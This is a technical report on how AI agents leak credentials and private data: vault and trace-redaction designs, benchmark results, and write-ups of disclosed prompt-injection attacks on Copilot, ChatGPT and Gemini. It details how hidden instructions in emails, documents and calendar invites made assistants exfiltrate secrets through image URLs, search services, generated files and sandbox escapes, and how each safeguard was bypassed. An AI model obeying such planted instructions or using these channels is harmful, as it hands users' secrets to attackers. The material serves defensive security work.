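*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of five stages. Someone puts a credential into a chat, a system prompt or a tool's settings. Software copies it to other places. An injection or an ordinary mistake by the model then leads to its disclosure or misuse. The credential authorises any action within its permissions. It keeps working outside the service until it expires or someone revokes it.

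Most of the copying in the second stage is normal behaviour. A chat service saves the conversation so the user can return to it. A model asked for a script that downloads invoices may write the token into the script, and a failed request may produce an error message that includes the request.

Secrets can also leak through an agent's memory. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that run continuously on a user's computer, such as OpenClaw. In 20 of the tasks, the user asks the agent to do routine work, such as fixing a database connection, and to save the findings. If the agent includes the password in its notes, it will read the password again at the start of every later conversation.

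Programming agents have left copies of secrets in public. When a developer lets Claude Code run a command and chooses not to be asked again, the program saves the exact command, including any password in it, in a settings file. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found these files in 103,617 public code repositories, 1,994 of which exposed secrets. Apiiro also found secrets in chat transcripts and agents' memory files. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) describes a separate scan of about 46,500 published software packages, which found the settings file in 428 packages and live credentials in 33 of those files.

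Credentials can leak without an attacker. Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak*, describes a programming agent that exposed production passwords by repeatedly reading entire configuration files over ten sessions. Deleting the original message or file leaves the other copies in place, so the owner has to revoke the credential and issue a new one.

### How a vault works

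With a vault, the invoice service could fetch mail like this:

1. The user connects the mailbox, and the mail provider issues a token that goes straight to the vault.
2. The vault records the token with a connector name, such as "mailbox-17", and the mail provider's address.
3. The agent receives the connector's name but not the token.
4. When the agent needs a message, it names the connector and describes the request.
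5. Trusted code, which the agent cannot change, checks that the request is going to the address recorded for that connector.
6. That code adds the token, sends the request and returns the mail provider's answer.

If a hostile invoice contains an instruction to print the token, the agent cannot comply because it does not have the token. If the instruction is to contact the attacker's server, the request goes out without the token because that server's address does not belong to the connector. A destination allow-list could block the request altogether.

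*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a security design for healthcare AI agents in which a separate, trusted program runs beside each agent. The agent sends its requests to this program, which adds the credential and forwards them. An attacker who takes over the agent can still send requests through the program, but cannot read the credentials. The program also limits how often the agent can send requests, how large they can be and where they can go. Before the organisation made this change, an audit of its agents found credentials in startup scripts, project files and configuration files that any user of the machine could read.

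### Sixteen probes of one vault

Kenney and colleagues tested Corvic Security Vault, a product of their employer, Corvic AI. On September 27, 2026, they ran two experiments in the sandbox where the product executes agents' code. One used a connector to GitHub, which hosts software projects, and the other used a connector to FRED, an economic data service. They wrote down in advance which result would count as secure for each probe.

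The testers first had to show that the vault was supplying a working credential, since a sandbox with no credential would also leak nothing. Their code sent GitHub a request containing no credential, and GitHub replied with the identity of the account. The vault must therefore have added the credential after the request left the code.

The researchers then searched the sandbox for credentials. They checked 20 environment variables (settings that the operating system passes to a program), 12 common locations for credential files, and the request as it was visible to the code before sending. None contained a credential. They also contacted three public services that send back whatever they receive, and no credential came back. OpenAI's API rejected their requests for lacking a credential, so the vault had not sent GitHub's key there. The researchers tried two internal addresses where programs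 on cloud machines can often obtain credentials, and neither responded.

All 16 probes had the secure outcome, but the FRED connector did not work. FRED requires its key in the web address, but the vault was set up to put it in a request header. FRED rejected the request, and the researchers found no sign that the key had leaked. Because they never saw the key work, the FRED experiment is weaker evidence than the GitHub experiment that a vault can use a key while hiding it.

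Kenney and colleagues acknowledge that sixteen hand-picked probes cannot give a failure rate. They did not test redirects, where a trusted address forwards a request elsewhere and badly written code might send the token with it. They also did not test an attack on the trusted service itself or check how the vault stores its keys. The probes support the basic design, but an outside team would need to test these other risks before anyone could call the product secure.

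The researchers also rated eight threats with and without the vault. Each score is the threat's likelihood multiplied by its impact, both on a scale of 1 to 5:

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Connector with too many permissions | 20 | 15 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Reuse of a stolen long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or error messages | 16 | 8 |
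| Wrongly configured connector | 9 | 6 |
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Credential sent to the wrong address | 20 | 4 |
| Credential found in the running program | 20 | 4 |

These scores are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. Excess permissions and injection remain the largest threats. In the researchers' figures, injection fell by 13 points, more than log leaks or misconfiguration, although Kenney and colleagues write that injection and excess permissions changed least. The low score for pasted secrets seems too low, because a vault does not stop a user from pasting a key into a chat. The researchers recommend a separate check that detects such keys and offers the user a connector instead.

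### Misusing a connection without its key

Even with a vault, the agent can act as a confused deputy. If a hostile invoice contains instructions to find bank details in the mailbox and email them to a supplier, the agent names the right connector and the vault adds the token. Without further checks, the vault cannot distinguish this request from one that came from the user.

The vault does make the theft easier to contain, because an attacker without the token can act only through the agent and only while the agent is running. The company can stop the attack by disabling the connector, and it can check its own records to see what the agent requested. But a single request may be enough to steal a valuable document.

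A vault also protects only the keys stored in it. If a user has saved another service's key in an email or a shared file, the model can read it there. Attackers have taken API keys through ChatGPT's connectors.

Narrow permissions limit what a manipulated agent can do. A read-only token would stop it from sending or deleting mail, but the narrowest read permission a mail provider offers may cover the whole mailbox. In that case, the code beside the vault can restrict access further, for example by fetching only the attachment of the message that has just arrived. Kenney and colleagues recommend that this code check the type of request, the amount of data and the user's own rights, and that a person approve transfers, deletions and bulk exports.

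Short-lived tokens limit how long a stolen copy is useful. A token that leaks at a random moment in its lifetime has half that lifetime left on average, which is 30 minutes for a one-hour token and 45 days for a 90-day one. Short lifetimes help most with copies in logs, which a thief may find days later, and least with an injected instruction that makes the AI service use the connection at once. The service usually renews short-lived tokens with a longer-lived refresh token, so the vault has to protect that token too.

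LiteLLM, an open-source program that connects applications to many AI models, had neither limit in place when it was attacked in 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), someone on the project published the master key to its experimental agent platform on May 27. The team flagged the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. On October 10, an attacker used it to enter the platform and extract a GitHub token.

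The platform needed that token only to propose code changes, but the token belonged to the organisation's owner and gave access to every repository. The attacker used this access to steal two engineers' tokens and publish a malicious version of LiteLLM, which people downloaded about 49,000 times. A master key that expired after a week would have been useless by October, and a token limited to proposing changes would not have given the attacker control of the code.

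The malicious version also looked for provider keys in LiteLLM's own database. Any system that stores many credentials in one place, including a vault, attracts such attacks. Kenney and colleagues cite a 2024 incident in which Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected unauthorised access to secrets its users had stored there. Narrow, short-lived tokens also reduce the damage if someone breaks into the vault.

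### What a trace records

Telemetry is the set of logs, traces and error reports that a service keeps about its own requests. A trace records each step of one request, so an engineer can see where it was slow or failed. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common names for the fields in these records. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists fields for the model's name, its settings and the number of tokens used. It also lists fields for the system prompt, every message sent to the model, the reply, the tool descriptions, and the arguments and results of each tool call.

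If a service fills in all of these fields and keeps its mailbox token in the prompt, every trace contains the token, even when the model ignores the attack. An agent usually resends its whole context with each model call, so a four-call task produces four copies of the token.

If an attack succeeds and the model copies the token into a reply or a web request, the token also enters the log fields for replies and tool arguments. A developer who has turned off the recording of prompts might still be recording those fields. A security control that blocks a request to the attacker's server can create another copy if it logs the full address with the token in it.

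More people can usually read traces than can open a vault. Engineers and support staff use traces to investigate complaints, and many companies send them to an outside monitoring firm. Agents may be able to read them too.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends that software not record prompts, inputs or outputs by default, but let developers turn recording on. For services that need the content, it suggests storing it elsewhere under separate access controls and putting only a reference in the trace. The document labels these conventions as under development, and OpenTelemetry has since moved them to a separate repository.

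Developers should check what their own tools do, because not all of them follow this advice. The AI SDK, a toolkit for building applications on language models, records inputs and outputs by default once a developer connects it to a telemetry system. Turning off content recording in OpenTelemetry traces may also not stop content from being uploaded, because OpenTelemetry lets software offer a separate upload function that should run whether or not the trace records the content.

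### One leak, two copies

Niu and colleagues showed how a single action can both send a credential out and store it locally. They ran 406 attack tasks on three agent platforms, using five models that newer ones have since replaced. For each task, they placed unique, made-up credentials in the agent's files, then used software to search for them in nine places, including the agent's reply, outgoing messages, memory and logs.

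In 22 of the tasks, the user asks the agent to send something, such as an email or a shared document, through a simulated set of Google services. The request is reasonable, but the material for it includes a credential. If the agent does not remove it, the credential reaches the outside service and the local log of tool calls at the same time. Recalling the email or deleting the shared document would leave the copy in the log.

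Ten other tasks test what happens when someone reads such a log. On the user's screen, all three platforms mask the credentials they recognise, but they write the same values in full to the log file. When the user later asks the agent what it has been doing, the agent reads the file and may repeat the credentials in its answer.

Agents' performance on these ten tasks depended heavily on the model. On a scale from 0 (everything leaked) to 1 (nothing leaked), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.91 on SeClaw, the platform with the most defences, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.03. SeClaw keeps fuller records of each session than the other platforms to help with security, but these records gave Gemini 3 Flash more to repeat and made the leak worse.

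In all, 146 tasks tested whether credentials would leak during ordinary work. Averaged over the five models, the attacks succeeded in 42.6% of these tasks on OpenClaw and 30.5% on SeClaw, which checks outputs for credentials. SeClaw differs from OpenClaw in several other ways, so the check may not be the reason for the lower rate. With Claude Opus 4.6, the rate was higher on SeClaw (17.1%) than on OpenClaw (8.2%). The researchers searched for the exact text of each credential, so they would have missed any that an agent had encoded or altered.

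None of the three platforms had a credential vault. Niu and colleagues judge from analysing the design, not from testing a vault, that one would cover nine of the ten kinds of leak in this group. The exception is leaks through the log, because tool arguments can contain sensitive material other than credentials, which for the invoice service would include bank details and prices.

### Leaks from monitoring companies

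A company that sends its traces to a monitoring firm also depends on that firm's security. SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* reports that hackers entered a cloud account belonging to Braintrust, which monitors and evaluates AI applications. Braintrust discovered the breach on May 4, 2026, and told customers the next day to replace the AI provider keys they had stored with it. Customers had given Braintrust these keys on purpose, so redacting traces would not have protected the keys. Narrow permissions and spending limits on each key would have helped more.

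Other breaches have exposed less. TechRadar's *I'm a cybersecurity professional* describes a breach at an analytics company used by OpenAI, which exposed the names, email addresses and browser details of some of OpenAI's API users. These details could help someone write a convincing fraudulent email, but they are not enough to log in to an account.

Intermediaries that pass requests to a model can keep logs too. In an experiment by the security company Dragos, resellers on an AI marketplace could read and keep customers' prompts using ordinary logging, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. The invoice company can't redact someone else's logs, so it has to remove secrets before sending the request. The model provider's retention terms determine what it keeps.

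### Ways to redact a trace

The most reliable way to keep secrets out of logs is not to record content at all. This works whatever form a secret takes, but it leaves engineers with little information to explain a wrong answer.

A less drastic option is to record only approved fields. Kenney and colleagues would keep the connector's name, whether a request was allowed or refused, and the numbers that link related records, but remove credentials, cookies and web addresses that contain secrets. This method fails when an approved field contains free text. An error field might hold a short code in one version of the software and a whole quoted request in the next, so the developer should restrict each field to a number or a fixed list of values where possible.

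Pattern matching masks anything that looks like a secret and keeps the rest of the text. It works well for keys with a recognisable prefix or a long random string. Apiiro found that two widely used scanners, Gitleaks and TruffleHog, mostly missed passwords inside saved commands, because such a password can look like an ordinary word. This finding shows a blind spot but does not give a miss rate, which would require a set of files in which researchers already knew every secret. A service can also search the text for the exact tokens stored in its vault, which finds all plain copies but not encoded ones.

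Trained detectors use the surrounding words as well, so they may recognise a password that has no special format. They miss some secrets and flag some harmless text, and harmless text is so common that even a low rate of false alarms matters. Suppose a service records 10,000 fields a day, ten of which contain a secret, and a detector finds 95% of the secrets but wrongly flags 1% of the other fields. The detector would miss one secret every two days on average and mask about 100 harmless fields a day. If the detector is a language model, a hostile document may be able to influence it.

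A keyed hash replaces a value with a fingerprint that still allows matching. The service computes

t = HMAC(k, x),

where x is the value, k is a secret key, and HMAC is a standard function that turns the two into a short code. The same value always gives the same code, so an investigator can see that two traces involved the same invoice without reading it. An ordinary hash, which uses no key, is unsafe for short values. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possibilities, and a computer that tries ten million a second would find the right one within ten seconds. With a keyed hash, the thief also needs k, which the company should store away from the logs.

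These methods work best together. A service could record approved fields, use keyed hashes for values it needs to match, and run a pattern search over what remains in case a developer made a mistake. It has to do all of this before the trace leaves the service, because a monitoring firm that removes secrets on arrival has already received them.

### An invoice trace before and after redaction

Suppose the invoice company still uses the wide request. A hostile invoice persuades the model to put the mailbox token into a web address, and an allow-list blocks the request. The trace might look like this:

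| Field | Full recording | Redacted |
|---|---|---|
| Time and trace number | 09:14, trace 4471 | Same |
| Tokens received by the model | 18,400 | Same |
| System prompt | Full text, including the $5,000 rule | Name and version of the prompt |
| Messages | 20 older documents, the hostile invoice and the mailbox token | Number of documents, and a keyed hash of the new invoice |
| Connector | Mailbox token | "mailbox-17" |
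| Tool call | Full web address, including the token | Name of the tool |
| Error | Text of the blocked request | "Destination refused" |
| Reply | Vendor, date and amount | Whether each value passed its checks |
| Stored content | None | Reference to a restricted copy |

The full trace contains the token in three fields that describe normal operation and again in the error. Anyone who can read that trace can open the mailbox while the token is valid. The redacted trace contains no token, business rule or customer document, but it still shows that the service blocked a request, when, and whose mailbox was involved. An engineer can also use the keyed hash to look for the same invoice in other traces.

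With the purpose-scoped request, there would be no token or tool call to record, but the invoice would still need protection because it may contain bank details.

### What investigators lose

The redacted trace does not contain the hostile text, so an investigator can see that something in the invoice led to a blocked request, but not what the attacker was trying to get or how the text was hidden. Without the text, the company cannot test whether a new model or prompt would resist the attack, or warn other companies what to look for. The keyed hash finds only exact copies, so changing the invoice number produces a different hash. An attack that triggered no error might leave nothing in the redacted trace to attract attention.

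A service can keep the text without showing it to everyone by storing it separately, as OpenTelemetry suggests. The service encrypts the document and the reply, stores them where only a few named investigators can open them, records each time someone does, and deletes them after a short period. The ordinary trace holds only a reference to them. The service should remove any known tokens before storing the text, since investigators need to see what the attacker wrote but don't need a working key.

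A shorter retention period protects privacy but leaves less time to notice an attack before the evidence is deleted. A service that handles 1,000 invoices a day would have 7,000 in the restricted store if it kept them for a week, compared with 365,000 if it kept them for a year. A thief would find far fewer invoices under the one-week period, but the company would have no copy of an invoice from an attack it discovered a month later. Keeping the redacted traces for longer and preserving the content of any call that fails a check would partly make up for this. The original email may also still be in the user's mailbox, and an investigator could retrieve it with the user's permission.

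Investigators should also be careful about using an AI agent to search this store. The hostile invoice is still an indirect injection when an agent reads it again, so the agent should have no tools that can send data out and no access to other customers' records.

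## Attacks demonstrated on commercial assistants

Most of the laboratory experiments used small agents that researchers had built as targets. Security researchers also attack finished products, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT, which customers connect to real mailboxes and files.

### What one successful attack proves

A researcher typically sets up a test account with invented secrets and gives the assistant a hostile email or file. If a secret reaches the researcher's server, they report the flaw to the vendor and usually wait for a fix before publishing. Many of these flaws receive a number in CVE, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and a severity score out of 10. The score reflects how easy an attack is and how much harm it could do, but not how often anyone tries it.

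One successful attack proves that all three conditions for a leak have occurred together in a real product, and disproves any claim that the product's safeguards stop every attack of that kind. It can't show how often ordinary attackers would succeed, because researchers can keep adjusting an attack until it works and have little reason to publish their failures. Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim Security, told Fortune (2025) that his team spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot.

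Most of these reports come from companies that sell protection against such attacks and so have a commercial reason to exaggerate the danger. A fix by the assistant's vendor is better evidence that a flaw was real.

The reports rarely mention real victims, but that is weak evidence that there were none. An attacker who copies a document leaves the original in place, and several of these attacks left nothing unusual on the user's screen. Vendors can search their own records for signs of an attack, but outsiders can't check how thorough the search was.

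### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching the employee's mailbox, files and Teams chats and adding what it finds to the model's context. Outsiders who can't use a company's Copilot can still email its employees. Aim Security's research team used this in EchoLeak, an attack it reported to Microsoft in January 2025.

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack on Copilot. An outsider sends an employee an email containing instructions. When the employee later asks Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot retrieves the email along with other material. The instructions tell Copilot to pick out the most sensitive item in its context and put it into the address of an image. When the employee's browser tries to load the image, it sends the address, including the secret, to the attacker.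 The attack is called "zero-click" because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. It works only if Copilot retrieves the email while answering a question, so the researchers wrote the email to match questions on many subjects.

The attack had to get past four safeguards:

| Microsoft's safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| A classifier that looks for injected instructions | The email read like a request to its human recipient |
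| A filter that removes outside links and images from answers | The filter missed a less common way of writing them |
| A list of sites from which the browser may load images | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch other addresses on request |
| References showing which emails an answer used | The email told Copilot not to mention it |

The researchers overcame these safeguards in stages. Their first version required the employee to click a link. The second used an image, but the browser blocked it because it came from an unapproved site. The third sent the request through Microsoft's SharePoint, which worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. Sending the request through Microsoft Teams instead removed the need for an invitation.

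Anything in Copilot's context could leak, including the chat history and any emails or files it had retrieved. Ravia writes that no setting available to a company's administrators would have prevented the attack. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on June 11. It found no evidence that anyone had used the attack against customers.

Reddy and Gujral (2025) call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production AI system, and describe earlier attacks as largely theoretical. However, the only known thefts were researchers' own tests. Willison considers EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. His description fits the record better, although EchoLeak was unusual in requiring so little action from the victim.

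Reddy and Gujral recommend separating outside content from internal documents, for example by marking it with tags that tell the model not to follow instructions inside. Such tags made no difference in the eBay team's experiment with a small model. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's patches reportedly let customers restrict Copilot's use of outside communications. This is more promising because a stranger's email can't influence an answer if Copilot never reads it, though Copilot may then miss useful information.

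### From EchoLeak to ReLeak

Other researchers kept finding ways to get data out of Copilot. The security company Varonis showed that one click on a link could start the theft by opening Copilot with the attacker's instructions already entered as the user's request. Its first such attack, Reprompt, worked on the personal version of Copilot. The Next Web reports that Microsoft learned of it in August 2025 and patched it in January 2026.

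Varonis then demonstrated a similar attack on the business version of Copilot. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) lists one-time login codes, emails and meeting details among the data at risk. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so email filters were unlikely to block it, and the data left through Bing, Microsoft's search engine. According to ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026), Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers and there were no reports of attackers using it. A third Varonis attack, described in TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, could also take data from Gmail and Google Drive accounts connected to the personal version.

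On December 3, 2026, the team that had found EchoLeak published ReLeak. The team now works as Cato AI Labs, because Cato Networks bought Aim Security in 2025. This time it used AI agents to write and test hostile prompts. Infosecurity Magazine reports that a single email could again make Copilot retrieve and send out emails, documents, financial information and anything else the employee had permission to open. The employee didn't have to open the email or approve an action.

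*Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that Copilot refused a direct instruction but followed one presented as a business requirement. Laboratory tests of disguised pages had found the same weakness. Microsoft's injection classifier, which had missed the EchoLeak email, also missed these emails.

The researchers found three separate outbound channels:

- **Images.** Copilot put the confidential information into an image's address, and Bing fetched that address from the attacker's server.
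- **Generated files.** Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with the information in it. Microsoft's own background software then opened the link.
- **The code sandbox.** Copilot can write and run Python code in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to have no access to outside networks. The researchers got around that restriction, and the code sent the information directly to their server.

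The file channel is easy to overlook because no data has to leave while the user is watching. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* explains that Copilot saved the file to the company's online storage, and that the background software could open the link after the chat ended. A filter that checked only Copilot's visible answers would have missed it.

Researchers at the data security company Rubrik used a document to make Copilot break out of its sandbox, according to Head Topics' Japanese report on the ChatMate attack. The flaw, which Microsoft fixed in April, contradicted the company's documentation, which stated that the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic. It was the second such failure that year. Check Point Research also found a hidden outbound channel in ChatGPT's code environment, although that attack began with a malicious prompt that the user pasted into the chat. A developer who relies on a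 sandbox should therefore test whether code inside it can reach the internet.

Cato reported the three ReLeak flaws between July 29 and August 20, 2026. Microsoft fixed the sandbox flaw on September 17, the generated-file flaw on November 11 and the image flaw on November 15. The sandbox flaw stayed open for at most 50 days after the report, and each of the others for at least 83. Anyone else who found a flaw could have used it until Microsoft fixed it. Cato knew of no affected customers.

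The sandbox flaw has a public CVE record with a severity score of 8.6. The records for the other two flaws were still empty in early December, so Cato was the only public source of details about them. The researchers didn't show all three channels working in a single attack, though an attacker would need only one of them.

### ChatGPT's connectors

ChatGPT's connectors let it search accounts such as Google Drive, Gmail and GitHub. In Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* demonstration, the user uploads a hostile document and asks for a summary. Text hidden from the user contains instructions for ChatGPT to search the connected Drive account for API keys and put them into the address of an image. The hidden text also includes a story about an urgent deadline to make the request seem reasonable.

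OpenAI had foreseen this channel, so ChatGPT checked whether an image's address was safe before showing it. The check rejected the researchers' first server, so they moved the image to their own account on a large cloud storage service that ChatGPT trusted. Customers of that service can see a log of requests for their files, so the keys appeared in the researchers' log.

Radware, another security company, reported ShadowLeak to OpenAI on June 18, 2025. The attack targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that works through many sources to answer a question. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* describes how one email with hidden text could make the agent add data from the user's Gmail inbox to a web address and open that address. The request came from OpenAI's servers instead of the user's computer, so security software at the user's company couldn't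 detect it. OpenAI told Radware on September 3 that it had fixed the flaw.

OpenAI also restricted ChatGPT to opening web addresses exactly as it found them, so it could not add anything to them, even when told to. This would seem to prevent it from using an address to send out a secret.

On September 26, Radware reported a way around the rule. In *ZombieAgent*, the attacker supplies a set of fixed addresses in advance, and the ones ChatGPT opens reveal the data. Opening one of 32 addresses, for example, conveys 5 bits. The rule limited how much data each request could carry, but the attacker could have ChatGPT make many requests.

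ZombieAgent could reach the user's connected accounts, chat history and ChatGPT memory (notes ChatGPT keeps about the user between conversations). Radware told OpenAI that one version worked 100% of the time. Its report doesn't give the number of attempts, so the figure is evidence that the attack was reliable in Radware's tests, but not that it would be reliable elsewhere.

ChatGPT's memory let an attack continue across conversations. OpenAI didn't let ChatGPT use its memory in a chat after it had used a connector, but ChatGPT could still use a connector after using its memory. A hostile file could therefore make ChatGPT save an instruction to read an email from the attacker before every answer. The user had to share the file only once for later conversations to leak. In another version, ChatGPT sent email addresses from the user's inbox to the attacker's server, which could then email the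 same attack to them.

OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent on December 16, 2025, 81 days after the report. According to Particle's *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, ChatGPT could no longer open links from emails unless the links appeared in a public index.

### A calendar as the way out

In January 2026, the security company Miggo described an attack on Google's Gemini assistant that placed an instruction in the description of a calendar invitation. When the user later asked Gemini about their schedule, it created a new event containing a summary of their private meetings. Under many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could read that event, so the attack sent nothing to an outside web address. Google fixed the flaw after Miggo reported it.

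A list of approved web addresses would not have helped, because the data never left Google Calendar. The employee database experiment leaked data in a similar way, through a table that the attacker could read.

### The cases compared

| Product and attack | Data reached | Outbound channel | Fix | Known abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot: EchoLeak | Anything in its context, including emails, files and chats | Image fetched through a Teams service | May 2025 | None, according to Microsoft |
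| Copilot: SearchLeak | Emails, login codes, meetings and files | Bing | By June 2026 | None reported |
| Copilot: ReLeak, images | Anything the employee could open | Image address fetched by Bing | November 15, 2026 | None known to Cato |
| Copilot: ReLeak, files | Same | Link opened by background software | November 11, 2026 | None known to Cato |
| Copilot: ReLeak, code | Same | Direct request from the sandbox | September 17, 2026 | None known to Cato |
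| ChatGPT: AgentFlayer | API keys in Google Drive | Image on a trusted storage service | No date in Zenity's report | None in Zenity's report |
| ChatGPT: ShadowLeak | Gmail inbox | Altered address opened by OpenAI's servers | By September 3, 2025 | None reported |
| ChatGPT: ZombieAgent | Connected accounts, chat history and memory | Choice among fixed addresses | December 16, 2025 | None in Radware's report |

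### Why closing one channel left others open

Each of these fixes dealt with one route, and researchers soon found another. Copilot leaked data first through a Teams service, then through Bing, generated files and the sandbox. ChatGPT leaked data first through an image on a trusted host, then through altered addresses, and then through unaltered ones.

Many of these routes ran through a service that the vendor trusted. The list of approved image sites that Ravia published in 2025 included Bing as well as Teams, and Bing became the channel for SearchLeak and one part of ReLeak. The allow-list that stopped leaks in the laboratory contained a single server, but Copilot's had dozens of entries, including services designed to fetch content from other sites.

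New features also give assistants more ways to send data out. An assistant that creates files, runs code and edits calendars has many more than one that only displays text. Cato's researchers concluded that Microsoft had made "too little progress" since EchoLeak. That is harsh, given that Microsoft fixed every flaw they reported, but it is fair about the flaws' common cause, because a stranger's email could still direct Copilot.

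OpenAI eventually adopted a broader rule, under which ChatGPT can load an address automatically only if it is in an index of addresses that OpenAI's crawler has found on the public web without access to anyone's conversations. Otherwise, ChatGPT must look for another source or show the user a warning. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a list of reputable sites isn't enough because many of them redirect visitors elsewhere, and a strict list causes so many warnings that people learn to ignore them.

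This works because an address that was public before the conversation is unlikely to contain a secret from it. The rule covers images as well as pages, so it would have blocked the altered addresses in AgentFlayer and ShadowLeak. It doesn't completely prevent leaks through the choice of which address to open, since an attacker's own pages may be in the index. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* suggests preventing an agent from opening the same address twice in a session, which would still allow a small leak. It also warns that the protection depends on every OpenAI developer knowing about the rule and applying it to new features.

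Anthropic also designed Claude's web tool to prevent this kind of theft. Willison admired the design but reports that a researcher found a vulnerability in it in 2026.

### Which attacks a purpose-scoped call would have stopped

In AgentFlayer, the clearest case, the user wanted a summary of one document. A call with only that document and no connectors would have produced the same summary and had no API keys to leak. ChatGPT might still have loaded the attacker's image, but its URL could have carried little except the attacker's own text.

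Whether limiting each call to the messages it needs would have contained EchoLeak and ReLeak depends on the employee's question. "Summarise this email" requires only one email, so a call limited to that email would have protected everything else. "What have we agreed with this supplier?" requires searching many messages, some from outside the company. The service could read each message in a separate call and combine restricted answers, as in the map-reduce pattern, but it would lose some of the detail that makes Copilot useful.

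Removing Copilot's tools but keeping the rest of its context would have closed two of ReLeak's three channels, file creation and code execution, because both require tools. The image channel would have stayed open, because the application loads images when it displays an answer. A developer who removes the tools therefore also has to display the answer as plain text or block outside images.

ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent exploited an agent that could read mail and open web pages in the same task. Questions about an inbox seldom need the web, so an agent without web access could have answered many of them without giving attackers a way to leak data through OpenAI's servers. Radware also tested a weaker version that used images, which removing web access would not have stopped. Switching off memory would have prevented the attack from continuing into later chats. A user who wants research that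 combines private mail with public sources would have to give up part of that service or approve each address before the agent opens it.

Gemini had to read the calendar, which contained the hostile invitation, to answer a question about it, but it did not need to create an event. Without the ability to create events, Gemini would still have read the private meetings alongside the attacker's text, but the attack could not have used a new event to send them out.

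SearchLeak and Reprompt put the attacker's words into the user's request, which the model is meant to follow. A service like the invoice extractor has no such entry point because the developer writes the request and the user cannot change it.

None of these attacks would have got another document or a mailbox token out of the invoice service's extraction call. But except in AgentFlayer and the simplest Copilot questions, the vendor could not have made the request as narrow as that call without taking away something the user had asked for.

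### The case for layered defence

Vendors of general assistants can't remove all private data or all tools, so they combine several imperfect protections. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that most of the attacks it knew of against ChatGPT failed because the model refused to take part. If the model complies, the check on web addresses is meant to catch the data before it is sent out. OpenAI doesn't give counts, but it reports that one attack from 2025 worked 50% of the time in testing when the user asked for research on the day's emails.

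OpenAI also argues that a separate filter for hostile text usually misses well-developed attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie. The failures of Microsoft's classifier in 2025 and 2026 support this. OpenAI instead designs the product so that a deceived model can do only limited damage. Purpose-scoped requests follow the same reasoning.

The earlier tests of ChatGPT and of Claude's browser safeguards are good evidence that layered defenses help. The months that Aim's researchers spent on Copilot suggest that these defenses also make attacks take more work.

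However, a layered defence may stop nearly all casual attacks and still fail every time against one built for that product. If four layers each stopped 90% of attacks and failed independently, only one attack in 10,000 (0.1⁴) would get through. The safeguards that EchoLeak bypassed did not fail independently, because its designers worked on them one at a time until a single email passed them all. AI agents that write and test prompts, like those Cato used for ReLeak, may also make such attacks easier to build.

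Michael Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity, doubts that companies can rely on limiting what an assistant can reach. In People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees*, he compares keeping sensitive data away from agents to Whac-a-Mole. He recommends assuming that agents will find the data and concentrating on detecting misuse quickly. Zenity sells security for AI agents, but the problem he describes is real. Copilot can open whatever its user has permission to open, and old sharing settings often give employees access to files nobody meant them to see. A company may therefore not know what its assistant can reach, whereas the developer of an extraction call can list what that call can reach.

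Detection can shorten an attack such as ZombieAgent, which continues from one chat to the next, but a single request can send out a password or a bank statement before anyone reacts. The customer may also have nothing to monitor. In ShadowLeak and the main version of ZombieAgent, the data went from OpenAI's servers to the attacker's, so only OpenAI could have seen it leave.

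## How often such attacks occur in practice

Outsiders can't search OpenAI's or Microsoft's records for signs of theft, but anyone can search the public web for planted instructions. Four groups published such searches in 2026. They counted attempts, meaning text that somebody had placed where a model might read it. An attempt succeeds only if a model follows the text, and it causes harm only if that has further consequences, such as someone getting a working key and using it.

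### Four searches of the public web

In April 2026, Google reported on a search for prompt injections in several monthly snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Each snapshot contains two to three billion pages. Software picked out pages containing phrases common in prompt injections, Google's Gemini model checked whether each passage fitted the page around it, and people reviewed the results. The last two steps were necessary because most pages with these phrases are articles about prompt injection.

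Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot of the web for 3,963 phrases. They added results from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for servers. They reviewed the matches, grouping near-identical ones, and kept those that worked as an instruction to an AI system. Fewer than half of the Common Crawl matches passed this review.

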